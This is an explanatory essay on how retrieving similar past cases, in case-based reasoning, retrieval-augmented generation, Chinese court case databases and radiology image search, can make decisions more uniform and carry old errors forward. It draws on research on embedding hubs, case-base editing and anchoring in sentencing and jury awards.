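# How retrieving similar past cases can make AI-assisted work more uniform and carry old errors forward

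## What precedent retrieval is and where it is used

Precedent retrieval means searching a store of past cases for those most like a new one and showing them to whoever has to deal with it. It can show a judge earlier judgments, a radiologist earlier scans, or a programmer earlier code. Lawyers often reserve the word "precedent" for rulings that later courts must follow, but a wider sense suits AI systems, in which a precedent is any past case that a person or model sees as a guide to a new one, whether or not it is binding. The store is called the case base, and retrieval itself is the step that ranks stored cases by their similarity to the new one and returns the top few.

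People worked from precedents long before computers did, but a single search system can now give the same few cases to thousands of people, or to a language model that answers thousands of requests. This may make decisions more accurate and consistent. It may also make them too uniform and repeat mistakes from the earlier cases.

### The case-based reasoning cycle

The standard account of the method comes from Aamodt and Plaza (1994). In *Case-Based Reasoning*, they surveyed programs that solved new problems by recalling old ones, and divided the work into four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain.

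A hypothetical refund request can go through all four. A customer of an online shop wants a refund for a pair of headphones. The shop accepts returns within 30 days of purchase, or of delivery if the parcel was late. She wrote 41 days after her purchase and says the parcel was late.

A retrieval program turns the request into descriptors (type of product, days elapsed, reason given, state of the goods), looks for stored cases that share them, and selects the best match. Suppose the best match is a request from last spring about a keyboard. It was made 44 days after purchase, the parcel had also been late, and a clerk granted the request in full. "Granted in full" is the recorded outcome, which is the decision, diagnosis or solution stored with a past case, and it may be wrong. Retrieval ends once the match is selected, before anyone has proposed anything for the headphones.

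Reuse can be as simple as copying the outcome. Here the old outcome needs to be adapted, because the keyboard came back sealed and the customer has worn the headphones. Aamodt and Plaza distinguish two ways to adapt it. One is to alter the old solution, perhaps by taking a fee off the full refund. The other is to replay the method that produced it, which here means looking up the delivery date in the courier's log, counting 30 days from that date, and inspecting the goods.

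Revision means testing the proposed solution and repairing it if it fails. For example, a supervisor might check the courier's log and find that the headphones arrived on time after all. Aamodt and Plaza point out that this step usually takes place outside the program and that the results may take time, as when a medical treatment takes months to show whether it worked. They would let a system use such a case in the meantime if it is marked as not yet evaluated. Customers complain when the shop wrongly refuses a refund but not when it wrongly grants one, so the generous mistakes seldom come up for revision.

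Retaining the case means storing it with index terms so that later searches can find it. The headphones case is then a precedent too. Failures are also worth keeping. In one of Aamodt and Plaza's examples, a set of measurements reminds a drilling engineer of an earlier blowout and a mistake he made then, in time for him to avoid repeating the mistake.

A stored case contains the facts of a problem, its outcome, and sometimes the reasons for that outcome. CASEY, a program for diagnosing heart failure that Phyllis Koton built at MIT, kept the causal explanation of each diagnosis and reused it on later patients. Many case bases don't include reasons, which matters most when the outcome is wrong. If last spring's clerk believed the keyboard's owner without opening the courier's log, a careful reader can spot the missing step in a record that lists what the clerk did. But when the record contains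 only "late parcel, granted in full", the next clerk learns that a complaint about a late parcel is enough to grant a claim.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

The same pattern reappears in retrieval-augmented generation, which places retrieved text in a language model's input before the model answers. Tao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, a survey of 152 papers, give its basic form in two formulas. A retriever *M*ᵣ takes a query *q* and selects some context *C*. A generator *M*g, which is the language model, then produces an answer *y* from the query and the context together:

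*C* = *M*ᵣ(*q*),  *y* = *M*g(*q*, *C*)

These formulas cover the retrieving and reusing steps of the 1994 cycle. They include no step for testing *y* or writing it back into the store. A system of this basic kind therefore leaves revision to its user and retains nothing. One benefit of retaining nothing is that a wrong answer does not automatically become a precedent.

Coding agents complete the cycle. A coding agent is a language model that reads, writes and tests code in a project over many steps, as in current products such as Claude Code and Codex. The agent searches the repository (the project's collection of files) for relevant code, writes a change, runs it, and searches again based on the result. Tao and colleagues write the outcome as *R*′ = *R* ⊕ Δ*R*, the old repository with the change applied. Later searches of the project run over *R*′, so the change becomes part of the case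 base whether or not anybody judged it worth retaining. Code is also an unusual kind of case, because a file holds a solution but often little record of the problem it solved or why its author chose that solution.

### Courts, hospitals and approval desks

Legal case search is the most developed use, and China has gone furthest in making it a duty. Precedents generally do not bind Chinese courts, but in July 2020 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance that requires judges to search for similar cases in some circumstances. According to the Library of Congress' article-by-article summary, *China* (2020), a judge must search when someone has proposed referring the case to the court's specialized judges' meeting or its adjudication committee, when the governing principles are unclear or not yet uniform, when a court president or division head asks for a search, or in "other relevant circumstances".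 These circumstances cover considerably fewer than all cases, although Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process*, describe the requirement as one on "all judges".

The guidance also sets the order of the search. The judge starts with the Guiding Cases, a small class selected by the Supreme People's Court, then checks that court's other model cases, the reference cases of the provincial high court, and finally judgments of the next higher court and the judge's own court. The search ends once a category yields a similar case. Courts "should refer to" a Guiding Case unless later law conflicts with it, and they may consider cases from the other categories. The Supreme People's Court Monitor noted in *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (2020) that the document is guidance and not a judicial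 interpretation, the form in which the court issues binding rules. In November 2021 the court extended the duty to search for cases that it hears itself, according to China Justice Observer's *SPC Further Regulates Similar Case Retrieval System*.

A broader text followed in 2024, after the court had opened a national case database. Wininger (2024) translates the main articles in *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Working Procedures for the Construction and Operation*. Under Article 19, courts at all levels "shall search" the database when hearing a case and decide with reference to similar cases in it. Article 21 lets judges use the reasoning from those cases in their own reasoning, but not as the basis for a judgment. Under Article 22, courts consider use of the database when they evaluate the quality of a judge's cases. The court's launch statement, as translated by China IP Law Update,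 likewise has judges search when hearing a case, without exceptions. Finder, in *Update on the People's Court Case Database*, reads the duty more narrowly, as requiring judges to include the database only if they are already making a similar-case search. On that reading, the 2020 triggers still determine who has to search. The wording of Article 19 favours the broader view, but busy courts may not apply it that way.

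Ten months after its launch, the database held 4,338 cases, all edited summaries rather than original judgments. The experienced judges Finder asked (an unscientific sample, as she says) all intended to consult it, but several thought it too small. One complained that the summaries leave out too many facts, and readers need those facts to tell whether two cases are alike. The database is still in use. *国家法官学院举办“人民法院案例库法答网使用与发展”研讨会* (Liu 刘, 2026) reports that a senior official of the court, at a July 2026 seminar, credited it with helping to unify the application of law.

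Clinical radiology, by contrast, hardly uses precedent retrieval. A radiologist puzzled by a shadow on a scan would search an archive with the image instead of keywords and get back scans that look like it. *Mind the gap*, a May 2026 review by Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues, reports that no commercial system of this kind exists for clinical radiology and that the few prototypes remain in academic settings. Other uses of AI are more common in the field. The review cites a figure of 48% of European radiologists who use AI to detect and classify findings and to write reports. One obstacle to retrieval is that few archives have a confirmed diagnosis for every scan. Spada and colleagues insist that each stored scan needs one, based on tissue analysis or another accepted standard, because a scan that looks very similar but carries a wrong label will mislead the radiologist.

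Recalling similar past cases is an old idea in offices that grant or refuse loans, refunds and expense claims. Aamodt and Plaza mention a financial consultant who recalls a company in similar trouble and recommends refusing the loan. Firms, unlike court systems, don't have to publish their search rules, so it is hard to say how many of these offices now use software to find similar cases.

### Why people use precedents, and what may go wrong

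The usual justification for retrieving precedents is that like cases should be treated alike. Zhang Qi (张骐), in *论类似案件应当类似审判* ("Similar cases should be tried similarly"), calls this a basic requirement of formal justice and argues that it restrains arbitrary use of a judge's discretion. It also lets people predict how a court will treat them. Outside the law, the reasons are more practical. A confirmed diagnosis on a similar scan is evidence about the current patient, and a shipyard that has already found the right valve can reuse that choice. General Dynamics began using a case-based system for such fitting problems in 1990. Aamodt and Plaza report an estimate that it handled 20,000 of them in under a year, for about 10% less than manual procedures would have cost.

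The principle that like cases should be treated alike holds only when the cases are alike in the respects that matter and the earlier one was decided correctly. If the earlier decision was wrong, following it repeats the error.

Precedent retrieval has three suspected risks. The first is anchoring, in which a value or answer seen first pulls a later judgement toward it. For example, a clerk who has just read "granted in full" may grant more than the facts warrant. The second is a narrower range of solutions. Designers who have seen an example tend to stay close to it, faults included, which psychologists call design fixation. If many designers see the same example, their work may also become less varied as a group, which is called homogenization. The third is inherited error, a flaw in new work that came from the past case it was based on.

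Any of these can do damage on a large scale only if the same cases keep coming back, they influence the judgement of whoever sees them, and nobody corrects the result. As a made-up example, suppose that at the refund desk the faulty keyboard case comes up in half of all requests that mention a late parcel, that it turns a right decision into a wrong one in 40% of those, and that supervisors catch three quarters of the resulting mistakes. Then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 5%, of such requests end wrongly because of one old case. The figure would be 20% without the supervisors, and zero if the search never returned the keyboard case.

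The links work somewhat differently for each harm. A single precedent can anchor a single clerk, but if every clerk sees a different one, some will be pulled upward and others downward, and across many decisions the effects will partly cancel. Loss of variety depends even more on repetition, since designers who each stay close to a different example may still be a varied group. It is also the hardest of the three harms to correct, because each design may be good, and a reviewer who looks at them one at a time will find nothing to object to.

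The rules around China's database are designed to make courts more likely to find the same precedents and follow them. The database's procedures generally allow no more than two reference cases on any specific legal issue, so courts that search on the same issue should find the same one or two. The way judges are evaluated gives them a reason to follow those cases. If the cases are sound, this makes the court system more consistent. But precedents influence judgement just as much when they are wrong, so evidence that they influence people does not by itself show that they do harm.

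### What retrieval is not

Much of the evidence cited on this subject concerns other things, such as algorithmic recommendations, which are easy to confuse with retrieved precedents. A recommendation answers the new case, for example by advising a lender to refuse a loan or judging a scan probably malignant, whereas a precedent gives the answer to an old case and leaves the reader to decide whether it fits the new one. HYPO, an early program for legal reasoning, used precedents to build arguments for both sides of a dispute instead of producing a single verdict. A bare recommendation gives its reader no comparable material for argument. People may follow recommendations and precedents to quite different degrees, so an experiment on recommendations cannot establish how closely people follow precedents.

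Output that a model generates from its training alone also differs from precedent retrieval. A language model can write a sorting function without looking anything up. Past code has shaped that function through the model's weights, but there is usually no particular case that a user could inspect, compare with the problem at hand, or remove from a store. If programs written with such a model resemble one another, the resemblance may be important even when retrieval did not cause it.

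Actual products combine all three. A coding agent retrieves files, draws on its training and recommends a change in a single reply, so comparing people with and without the product cannot show which part made the difference. To isolate the effect of retrieval, an experimenter has to keep the new case the same and change the precedents. Wang and colleagues did this with 94 criminal law students, who sentenced the same four defendants after reading lists of past judgments that differed in severity.

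## Which past cases the system returns

In their sentencing experiment, Wang and colleagues controlled which judgments each student read. In ordinary use, a ranking program selects the cases, which affects whether a faulty precedent reaches one user or thousands. Research on ranking can show how often a system returns the same cases, but it mostly doesn't measure what readers do with them, so it can't show how strongly those cases influence anyone.

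### From a case to a ranked list

The program converts every case into a form it can compare, scores each stored case on its similarity to the new one, and returns the *k* cases with the highest scores. The value of *k* is usually small, such as 3 or 10.

Keyword methods such as BM25, the standard one, score a stored case by the words it shares with the query. Rare words add more to the score than common ones, and each repetition adds a little more. BM25 also lowers the scores of long documents, because they contain more words of every kind. At the refund desk, "courier" would add a lot to the score, while "refund", which appears in every record, would add almost nothing. Wang and colleagues used judgments from a collection in which BM25 had picked, for each criminal case, the 30 best matches out of more than 55,000. They sorted the 30 by severity of sentence and divided them into a light,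 a middle and a harsh ten. They could build both a lenient list and a harsh one from the same 30 "similar" cases, so a match in wording is only a weak guide to the outcome.

Embedding methods compare vectors. An embedding model turns a text or an image into a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, and its training places items with related content close together. It can match "late parcel" with "delayed delivery", which share no words. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the vector **q** of the new case and the vector **d** of a stored one:

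cos(**q**, **d**) = (**q** · **d**) / (|**q**| |**d**|)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

A system can also compare cases using plain measurements. *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval* (Choe, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a search system for CT scans of obstructive lung disease. Software measures how much of the lung has emphysema, how large the damaged patches are, how thick the airway walls are, and how many small blood vessels lie near the lung's surface. The system divides each value by the 95th percentile for that measurement, compares scans by cosine distance, and returns the closest five of 600. Cosine distance ignores the overall magnitude of the values, so two scans would count as a perfect match even if every value in one were double that in the other.

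The team tested the system on 50 patients whose lungs looked unchanged on a second scan about three years after the first. Each patient's first scan was in the store and should have been the best match for the second. It ranked first for 20 of the 50 patients and in the top five for about two thirds. Two radiologists then rated the returned scans and judged 64.8% of them similar to the new one. The share fell from 81% for the first-ranked scan to 50% for the fifth. Any top-*k* search returns *k* cases, however poor the last few are, unless somebody sets a minimum score. One radiologist judged 53% of the scans similar and the other 76%, and their agreement was moderate (κ = 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

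### Similar is not the same as relevant

Some of that disagreement probably comes from the question itself, because two cases can be alike in one respect and different in another. A search for the headphones case may well return other cases about headphones, since much of the record describes the product. But the clerk needs cases about disputed delivery dates, whatever was in the parcel.

Spada and colleagues make the same point about radiology. For diagnosis, cases should be similar in lesion shape and confirmed disease. For judging a treatment, they should be similar in how the lesion's volume changes over time, and in an emergency, in its location and urgency. Current systems combine all of these in one embedding space and produce a single score. According to the review, no existing system lets a clinician choose the kind of similarity when searching. A radiologist who wants to know whether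 a tumour is responding to treatment may get five tumours of the same shape, with nothing on the screen to show that they weren't matched on change in volume.

A single vector space has another limit that better training cannot remove. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that the number of dimensions caps how many different top-*k* sets a search can return. For example, if ten precedents lie along a line, in one dimension, and a search returns the two nearest to the query, it can only return neighbours. That makes 9 of the 45 possible pairs available, and the first and last precedents never appear together. Real embeddings have far more dimensions and allow many more combinations, but even the best models of the time failed on a data set of very simple queries that Weller and colleagues built. If a sound decision requires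 two precedents that lie far apart, one search may be unable to return both.

### Hubs

Suppose a store holds 1,000 cases, and 1,000 users each make one query that returns three cases (*k* = 3). The queries return 3,000 results in total, so the average case appears three times. A case that appears far more often than that is a hub. If a hub appears 150 times, it reaches 15% of the users, and any error in it gets 50 times the average exposure.

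Hubs can arise from geometry alone. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) generated 10,000 random points, listed the five nearest neighbours of each, and counted how many lists each point appeared on. The average was necessarily five. When the points had three coordinates, the counts stayed fairly close to that average, but with 100 normally distributed coordinates, a few points appeared on hundreds of lists.

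For random data of this kind, the typical distance from the centre grows roughly as the square root of the number of dimensions, while the spread of those distances hardly changes. Most points therefore lie in a relatively thin shell far from the centre, with a few slightly inside it. In any number of dimensions, a point nearer the centre is also nearer, on average, to all the others. Radovanović and colleagues proved that for normally distributed data this advantage eventually grows as dimensions are added. This is why the inner points appear on far more lists.

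Real data form clusters, and hubs tend to sit near the cluster centres. Across 50 real data sets, those with more dimensions tended to have more uneven counts (a rank correlation of 0.62). The correlation was stronger with the number of dimensions along which the data really vary (0.80). At the refund desk, a hub might be a very typical late-parcel case. It appears on the lists because of its position, whether or not the clerk decided it correctly.

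Each query returns *k* cases, so when a hub takes more of the places, fewer are left for other cases. Radovanović and colleagues use the term "antihubs" for points that appear on few lists or none. *The Crowded Embedding Space* (2026) models the same loss for niche documents. In its model, the chance that a niche document is the nearest match falls exponentially as documents on popular topics crowd the space around it.

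*HypRAG* (2026) gives counts for 6,980 queries over 100,000 web passages, with ten results per query. An ordinary embedding model never returned 74.3% of the passages. The queries filled only 69,800 places, so at least 30.2% of the passages had to be left out, and about half would have been if the places had been assigned at random. The excess over a half comes from some mixture of hubs and real differences in usefulness. The share of passages never returned also depends heavily on the model's design. In a second model it was either 97.45% or 61.6%, depending only on how the model combined the words of a passage into one vector, which a user of the search would not know.

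Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, measured how often individual hubs appear in query results. Their store held 100,000 financial, medical and scientific documents, and each query returned ten, so the average document appeared for 0.01% of queries. Among the 1,000 most frequently returned documents, the median appeared for 0.11% of queries (11 times the average) and the 99th percentile for 0.29% (29 times). My invented hub, at 50 times the average, is more extreme than either.

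The measured ratios may not hold in a store of 1,000 cases with *k* = 3, but if they did, a typical hub would reach about 3% of users and an extreme one about 9%. Pathak and Sharma also found that overviews and definitions, despite their breadth, were no more hub-like than documents picked at random, so an editor who tried to identify hubs by reading the cases would probably pick the wrong ones.

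Embeddings can spread exposure more evenly than keywords do. In *T-Retrievability*, Chang, Meng and Ganguly (2025) ran 101,093 real Bing queries over 8.8 million passages and calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every passage gets equal exposure and approaches 1 when a single passage gets all of it. BM25, a keyword method, scored 0.47, while two learned rankers scored 0.39 and 0.40 and also found more relevant passages. Chang and colleagues warn against reading any such figure as pure bias, since some documents answer more questions than others.

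A small collection of past cases can cause far more repetition than any hub, meaning a case that the system retrieves for unusually many queries. China's national case database is an example, because it usually limits each legal issue to two reference cases.

### Popularity, and differences between databases

Some systems deliberately include popularity in the score. Mart (2017), in *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact*, describes how the American legal databases Ravel and Casetext counted citations from other cases when ranking judgments. An earlier analysis found that Google Scholar gave citation counts the most weight. Counting citations makes sense because a judgment that many later judges cited has probably been useful. But it can also bring more citations to judgments that already have the most. Suppose two equally apt judgments have 10 and 9 citations, and a database shows only the first.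 If 50 of the next 100 lawyers cite the case they see, the counts become 60 and 9. Mart did not track citations over time, so the study cannot show how strong this effect is in practice.

Mart measured whether different databases return the same cases. Research assistants ran 50 searches in six databases and compared the top ten results. They limited each search to the reported federal cases of one jurisdiction so that the collections searched were nearly identical. On average, 40% of the cases appeared in only one database's results, and about 7% appeared in all six. In *Results May Vary*, a summary for the ABA Journal, Mart reported a 28% overlap between the two oldest services, Westlaw and Lexis Advance.

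Those searches date from 2015. The algorithms were already changing then and have changed since. In 2016, Mart repeated a 2013 Lexis Advance search for "right to receive information". Seven of the ten results were new, although all seven cases had been in the database in 2013.

Newer embedding models differ to a similar degree in the results they return. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2024) compared 19 of them on five collections, averaging over 25 queries in each, and measured overlap as the number of shared results divided by the number of distinct results in the two lists. Most pairs scored below 0.5 for the top ten, meaning they shared fewer than seven results. On the largest collection, one of OpenAI's models and the open model that generally resembled it most scored 0.18, or about three shared results out of ten. One group of three models returned very similar results, so models with different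 brand names can still produce similar lists.

These differences keep work from becoming as uniform as it otherwise would, because two firms that search the same collection with different models will often work from different precedents. This holds only while users are spread over several systems, and acquisitions can reduce that number, as when LexisNexis bought Ravel in 2017. Some of the cases unique to one database were also poor matches, since Mart's assistants judged 67% of Westlaw's results relevant, 57% of Lexis Advance's, and only 40% to 45% of those from the other four.

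### What the store leaves out

The system can only rank the cases somebody kept, and many stores keep only accepted work. A code repository contains the version that passed review, while failed attempts are usually lost or kept outside the search. If a team tried a design 20 times and it worked 8 times, a store of successes contains only those 8 cases, so the design appears to work every time when its true success rate was 40%. Aamodt and Plaza's advice to keep failures addresses this problem. A coding agent that saves notes on its own work also has to choose what to keep.

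Spada and colleagues call for confirmed diagnoses, a sensible quality rule that can still make a store of past cases unrepresentative. Doctors take tissue for analysis (a biopsy) mainly from patients who worry them. Imagine 1,000 patients with a similar shadow on their scans, of whom 100 have cancer. If doctors biopsy 90 of those 100 and 90 of the 900 harmless cases, a store restricted to biopsied patients holds 180 scans, half of them cancers. Even if every label is correct, a radiologist who retrieves a handful of matches will see cancer in about half of them, when the rate among such patients is one in ten. Spada and colleagues also accept other clinical standards and ask for documented follow-up, which would bring in some of the harmless cases that weren't biopsied.

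### Making the list more varied

One remedy changes how the program fills the list. Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed maximal marginal relevance in 1998 to stop search results from repeating one another. The program picks cases one at a time, and each time takes the case *d* with the highest value of

λ · sim(*d*, *q*) − (1 − λ) · max sim(*d*, *s*)

Here *q* is the new case, *s* ranges over the cases already picked, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between the two terms. The first term raises a case's score for similarity to the new case, and the second lowers it for similarity to the closest case already picked.

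Suppose λ = 0.5 and there are three candidates. A has a similarity of 0.90 to the new case, B has 0.88, and C has 0.70. B is almost a copy of A, with a similarity of 0.95 between them, while C and A have a similarity of only 0.20. A goes first, since there is nothing yet to repeat. For the second place the scores are:

- B: 0.5 × 0.88 − 0.5 × 0.95 = −0.035
- C: 0.5 × 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.25

The system picks C second, whereas an ordinary ranking would pick B. With these numbers, B would come second only if λ were above about 0.81.

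The reader now sees two different precedents instead of one precedent twice. That may matter even more when the reader is a language model, because near-copies influence models more strongly. However, the second case is less similar to the new one. The method also doesn't change which case ranks first, so a hub in first place stays there, and everybody who submits the same query still gets the same list. Each list becomes more varied, but the lists that different users get may not differ more from each other.

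A penalty for similarity can also remove the wrong case. Suppose A and B are two nearly identical late-parcel requests, and one clerk granted A while another refused B. The next clerk would learn more from seeing both than from anything else in the store, because the different outcomes show that the decision is open to dispute. A penalty based on the facts alone would drop B because it resembles A. A designer who wants to show disagreement would have to compare recorded outcomes as well.

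### Editing the case base

The other remedy changes the store. Dennis Wilson published a simple rule for this in 1972. It compares each stored case with its nearest neighbours, typically three, and marks the case if its outcome differs from the one most of them have. Once the whole store has been checked, it deletes all the marked cases. The rule is based on the assumption that a case at odds with its neighbours is probably a mistake, which is often right when the errors are scattered clerical ones.

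In *Remembering to Forget* (1995), Barry Smyth and Mark Keane instead wanted to shrink large case bases, which slow the search, without reducing their competence, meaning the range of problems they can solve. They asked which stored problems each case could solve and which other cases could solve the same ones. Their method first deletes any case that solves only problems another case already covers. It then deletes members of groups that all solve the same problems, since one per group is enough, followed by cases that bridge areas other cases cover separately. It deletes pivotal cases last because no other case can replace them.

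The two methods have opposite effects on a case whose outcome differs from its neighbours'. Suppose the shop refunds faulty goods even after the 30-day limit, and the case store contains one such refund, surrounded by ordinary late requests that clerks rightly refused. Wilson's rule deletes the refund, which removes the only record of the exception. Smyth and Keane's method would keep it as pivotal, because none of its neighbours leads to the right answer. But if the method treats recorded outcomes as correct, it would keep a lone mistake for the same reason.

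A shared mistake is harder still to catch. If four clerks granted late-parcel claims without opening the courier's log, each of their cases has three neighbours that agree with it, so all four pass Wilson's check. If a fifth clerk opened the log and refused a similar claim, the rule deletes that case because its neighbours disagree with it. Smyth and Keane's method might reduce the four bad cases to one, but that one would still give the next clerk the wrong answer.

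Agreement between neighbours is good evidence only when their errors are independent. If each of three neighbours has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, at least two of them will be wrong 2.8% of the time. If the clerks in all three copied the same earlier case, that figure rises to 10%, and adding more neighbours copied from that case does not lower it. Checking the delivery date in the courier's log would expose the error, because the log does not depend on earlier clerks' decisions.

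## How past outcomes pull human judgement

A faulty precedent does harm only when it changes somebody's decision, even if it ranks first in every search. The usual explanation for such a change is anchoring, though the best-known demonstration of anchoring did not involve past cases. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel numbered from 0 to 100, rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. Everyone then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and estimated the true percentage. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, while those who saw 65 estimated 45%. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number in front of them, adjust it towards what they believe, and stop too early.

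A rough measure of the pull is the gap between the two answers divided by the gap between the two anchors, which here is 20/55, or 36%. It would be 0% if people ignored the wheel and 100% if they gave its number as their answer.

Legal training doesn't remove the effect. In a 2006 experiment by Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, legal professionals threw loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter. Those who rolled a low number gave five months on average, compared with eight months for those who rolled a high number.

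### When following a precedent is a mistake

People were wrong to give the wheel and the dice any weight because neither carried information, but a past case usually carries some. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, gives the example of a buyer who works out an offer for a four-bedroom house by starting from the price of the three-bedroom house next door. This is also anchoring, but it is a sensible way to start. It goes wrong only if the buyer adds too little for the extra bedroom or the neighbour overpaid.

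Collins objects to the label "anchoring bias" for people who follow a computer's advice, particularly as Rastogi and colleagues (2022) use it. Rastogi and colleagues asked online workers to predict whether students would pass a course, and showed them a simple statistical model's prediction for each student. They told the workers that the model was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice examples on which it achieved that accuracy. In the 36 test cases, they reversed eight of the model's predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58%. Workers who had 25 seconds per case rejected the reversed predictions more often than workers who had 10 seconds, and Rastogi and colleagues concluded that extra time weakens anchoring.

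In their second experiment, people who worked without the model did better on the cases it got wrong than people who saw its predictions. Collins points out that people who saw the predictions did much better on the cases it got right. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Someone who has heard that a source is right 85% of the time, and has watched it perform that well, has good reason to follow it. The experiments also recorded only whether a worker agreed with the model, so they can't distinguish a worker who started from the model's answer and adjusted too little from one who deferred to it.

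This is a fair defence of the workers, but a person who sensibly trusts a misdescribed source will still get the reversed cases wrong. Users of a case base are in a similar position, because a search typically returns the closest matches without showing how often their recorded outcomes were right.

Collins also argues that people more often give algorithms too little weight than too much. In data from Dietvorst and colleagues (2018), people who chose to use a forecasting model could change ten of its forecasts, and their changes made the forecasts worse on average. That evidence comes from tasks in which the model forecasts better than people do, whereas a precedent may be better or worse than its reader's own judgement and should be weighted accordingly.

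### One reviewer and ten reviewers

A simple model shows how much weight is right. A clerk at the refund desk has to decide what percentage of the price to return for worn goods. Her estimate *e* combines the percentage in a precedent, *p*, with her own independent reading of the new case, *r*:

*e* = *w* · *p* + (1 − *w*) · *r*

The weight *w* ranges from 0, where she ignores the precedent, to 1, where she copies it. Her reading differs from the right answer by a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The precedent's error is also random, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and includes both mistakes in the old decision and differences between the two cases.

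The usual measure of accuracy is the mean squared error, the average of the squared distances from the right answer. For one clerk it is

(1 − *w*)² · 10² + *w*² · 6²

Without the precedent (*w* = 0), this comes to 100, and with *w* = 0.5 it comes to 25 + 9 = 34. The precedent removes about two thirds of her error even though it is faulty too, because the two errors are independent and partly cancel.

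Now let ten clerks judge the same goods and let the shop take the average of their estimates. Their reading errors are independent, so averaging divides that part by ten. But they all read the same precedent, and averaging does nothing to an error they share:

(1 − *w*)² · 10² / 10 + *w*² · 6²

Without the precedent the result is 10. With *w* = 0.5 it is 2.5 + 9 = 11.5, so the clerks' average is slightly less accurate even though each clerk is much more accurate. Averaging would have removed most of the clerks' own errors anyway, so the precedent reduces the panel's error by only 7.5, and it adds 9 that averaging can't remove.

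| Mean squared error with *w* = 0.5 | One clerk | Average of ten clerks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No precedent | 100 | 10 |
| All see the same precedent | 34 | 11.5 |
| Each sees a different precedent | 34 | 3.4 |

The last row assumes that the ten precedents have independent errors. Ten clerks with ten different precedents do better than either of the other groups, which shows that the panel's loss comes from sharing a precedent.

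The best weight for the precedent also depends on whether a clerk decides alone or on a panel. A clerk working alone does best with *w* = 100/(100 + 36), or about 0.74. A panel of ten that shares one precedent does best with *w* = 10/(10 + 36), or about 0.22, which reduces its error to 7.8. A clerk who gives the precedent half the weight uses it too little when she decides alone and too much when she sits on the panel, so nobody can tell just from her behaviour whether she is biased.

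For any particular precedent the error is a fixed amount, and it helps to split the mean squared error into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average estimate and the right answer, and variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their average. If the precedent is 12 points too high and *w* is 0.5, every clerk's estimate is 6 points too high on average. One clerk's mean squared error (bias squared plus variance) is then 36 + 25 = 61, which is still lower than the 100 without a precedent. The panel's is 36 + 2.5 = 38.5, almost four times what it would have been without one.

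Refund desks rarely use panels, but they decide many requests from one precedent. The first column of the table applies if each request is a separate matter between the shop and a customer, while the second fits better if the shop cares about the total it pays out.

The model can overstate the gain from precedents because it treats the clerk's own reading as independent of them. A clerk who has just read "granted in full" may inspect the headphones less closely. If she does, some of the precedent's error gets into her reading, and the gain shrinks.

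### Past awards and mock jurors

American juries receive little guidance on how much to award for pain and suffering, and their awards are hard to predict. In 2001 the appeals judge Richard Posner recommended telling the judge or jury about awards in similar cases. Critics replied that the earlier cases might not be comparable and would distort the new award. Bavli and Mozer tested both sides of this argument in a large randomized trial, *The Effects of Comparable-Case Guidance on Awards for Pain and Suffering* (2019).

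Showing juries prior awards may introduce some bias, but it also reduces the variance of their awards, which may make up for the bias. In a case worth $100,000, four juries that award $0, $50,000, $150,000 and $200,000 are right on average. Four juries that award $90,000, $93,000, $97,000 and $100,000 average $95,000, which is a little low, but most plaintiffs and defendants would prefer the second set of awards.

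The participants were online workers who read a paragraph about one of two cases. Some set punitive damages in a case where a carmaker had concealed an airbag defect and a driver had suffered brain damage. Others set an award for a 29-year-old woman's pain and suffering in a case where a company had dumped industrial waste in a river and she was dying of cancer. Control groups received only these facts and a standard jury instruction. Everyone else also saw what juries had awarded in similar past cases, as a list of five awards, a range or an average. They read that the judge meant this only as guidance, which they could use or not.

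Bavli and Mozer constructed the prior awards themselves, using a pilot study in which 400 people set awards without guidance. They centred the "unbiased" prior awards on the pilot's median and the "biased" ones on its 30th percentile. The unbiased awards averaged $2 million for pain and suffering and $1 million for punitive damages, while the biased ones averaged $1 million and $100,000. The lists and ranges also came in narrow and wide versions. For pain and suffering, the narrow unbiased list ran from $1.12 million to $4.7 million and the wide one from $200,000 to $15 million. This first experiment had 5,458 participants in 22 groups. A second, with 2,521 participants, used only lists and tested prior awards that were about three times too high.

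Participants saw the recorded outcomes of supposed past cases but none of the facts, so they could not tell when a case was a poor match and discount it. This tested the influence of past outcomes alone.

Low prior awards led to lower new awards than unbiased sets did, and high prior awards led to higher ones. Biased sets with a narrow range shifted awards more than those with a wide range and the same centre, so people seem to give more weight to precedents that are close to one another. Unbiased sets left the median award unchanged, although some other measures of award size changed. The effect isn't limited to bare figures. The law students in Wang and colleagues' experiment, who read past judgments, also tended to give harsher sentences after a harsher list.

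The effect on spread, which Bavli and Mozer measured as the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, was less uniform. For punitive damages, prior awards narrowed this gap overall. For pain and suffering, several tests showed a wider gap, because some of the sets included awards of up to $15 million, while the 75th percentile of unguided awards was $5 million. The second experiment used prior awards that were closer together, and the gap narrowed in every condition. Showing people precedents with similar outcomes makes their decisions more alike, but precedents with widely varying outcomes can increase the spread.

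Participants who saw prior awards were much less likely to set extreme ones. Only 0.9% of them set punitive damages above $50 million, compared with 5.2% of participants without guidance. For pain and suffering, 1.3% set awards above $100 million, compared with 4.1% without guidance.

Mean squared error fell in every condition of both experiments, including those with biased awards in the first. In two conditions of the second experiment, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Bavli and Mozer conclude that prior awards improve accuracy even when the earlier cases aren't comparable, unless the mismatch is extreme.

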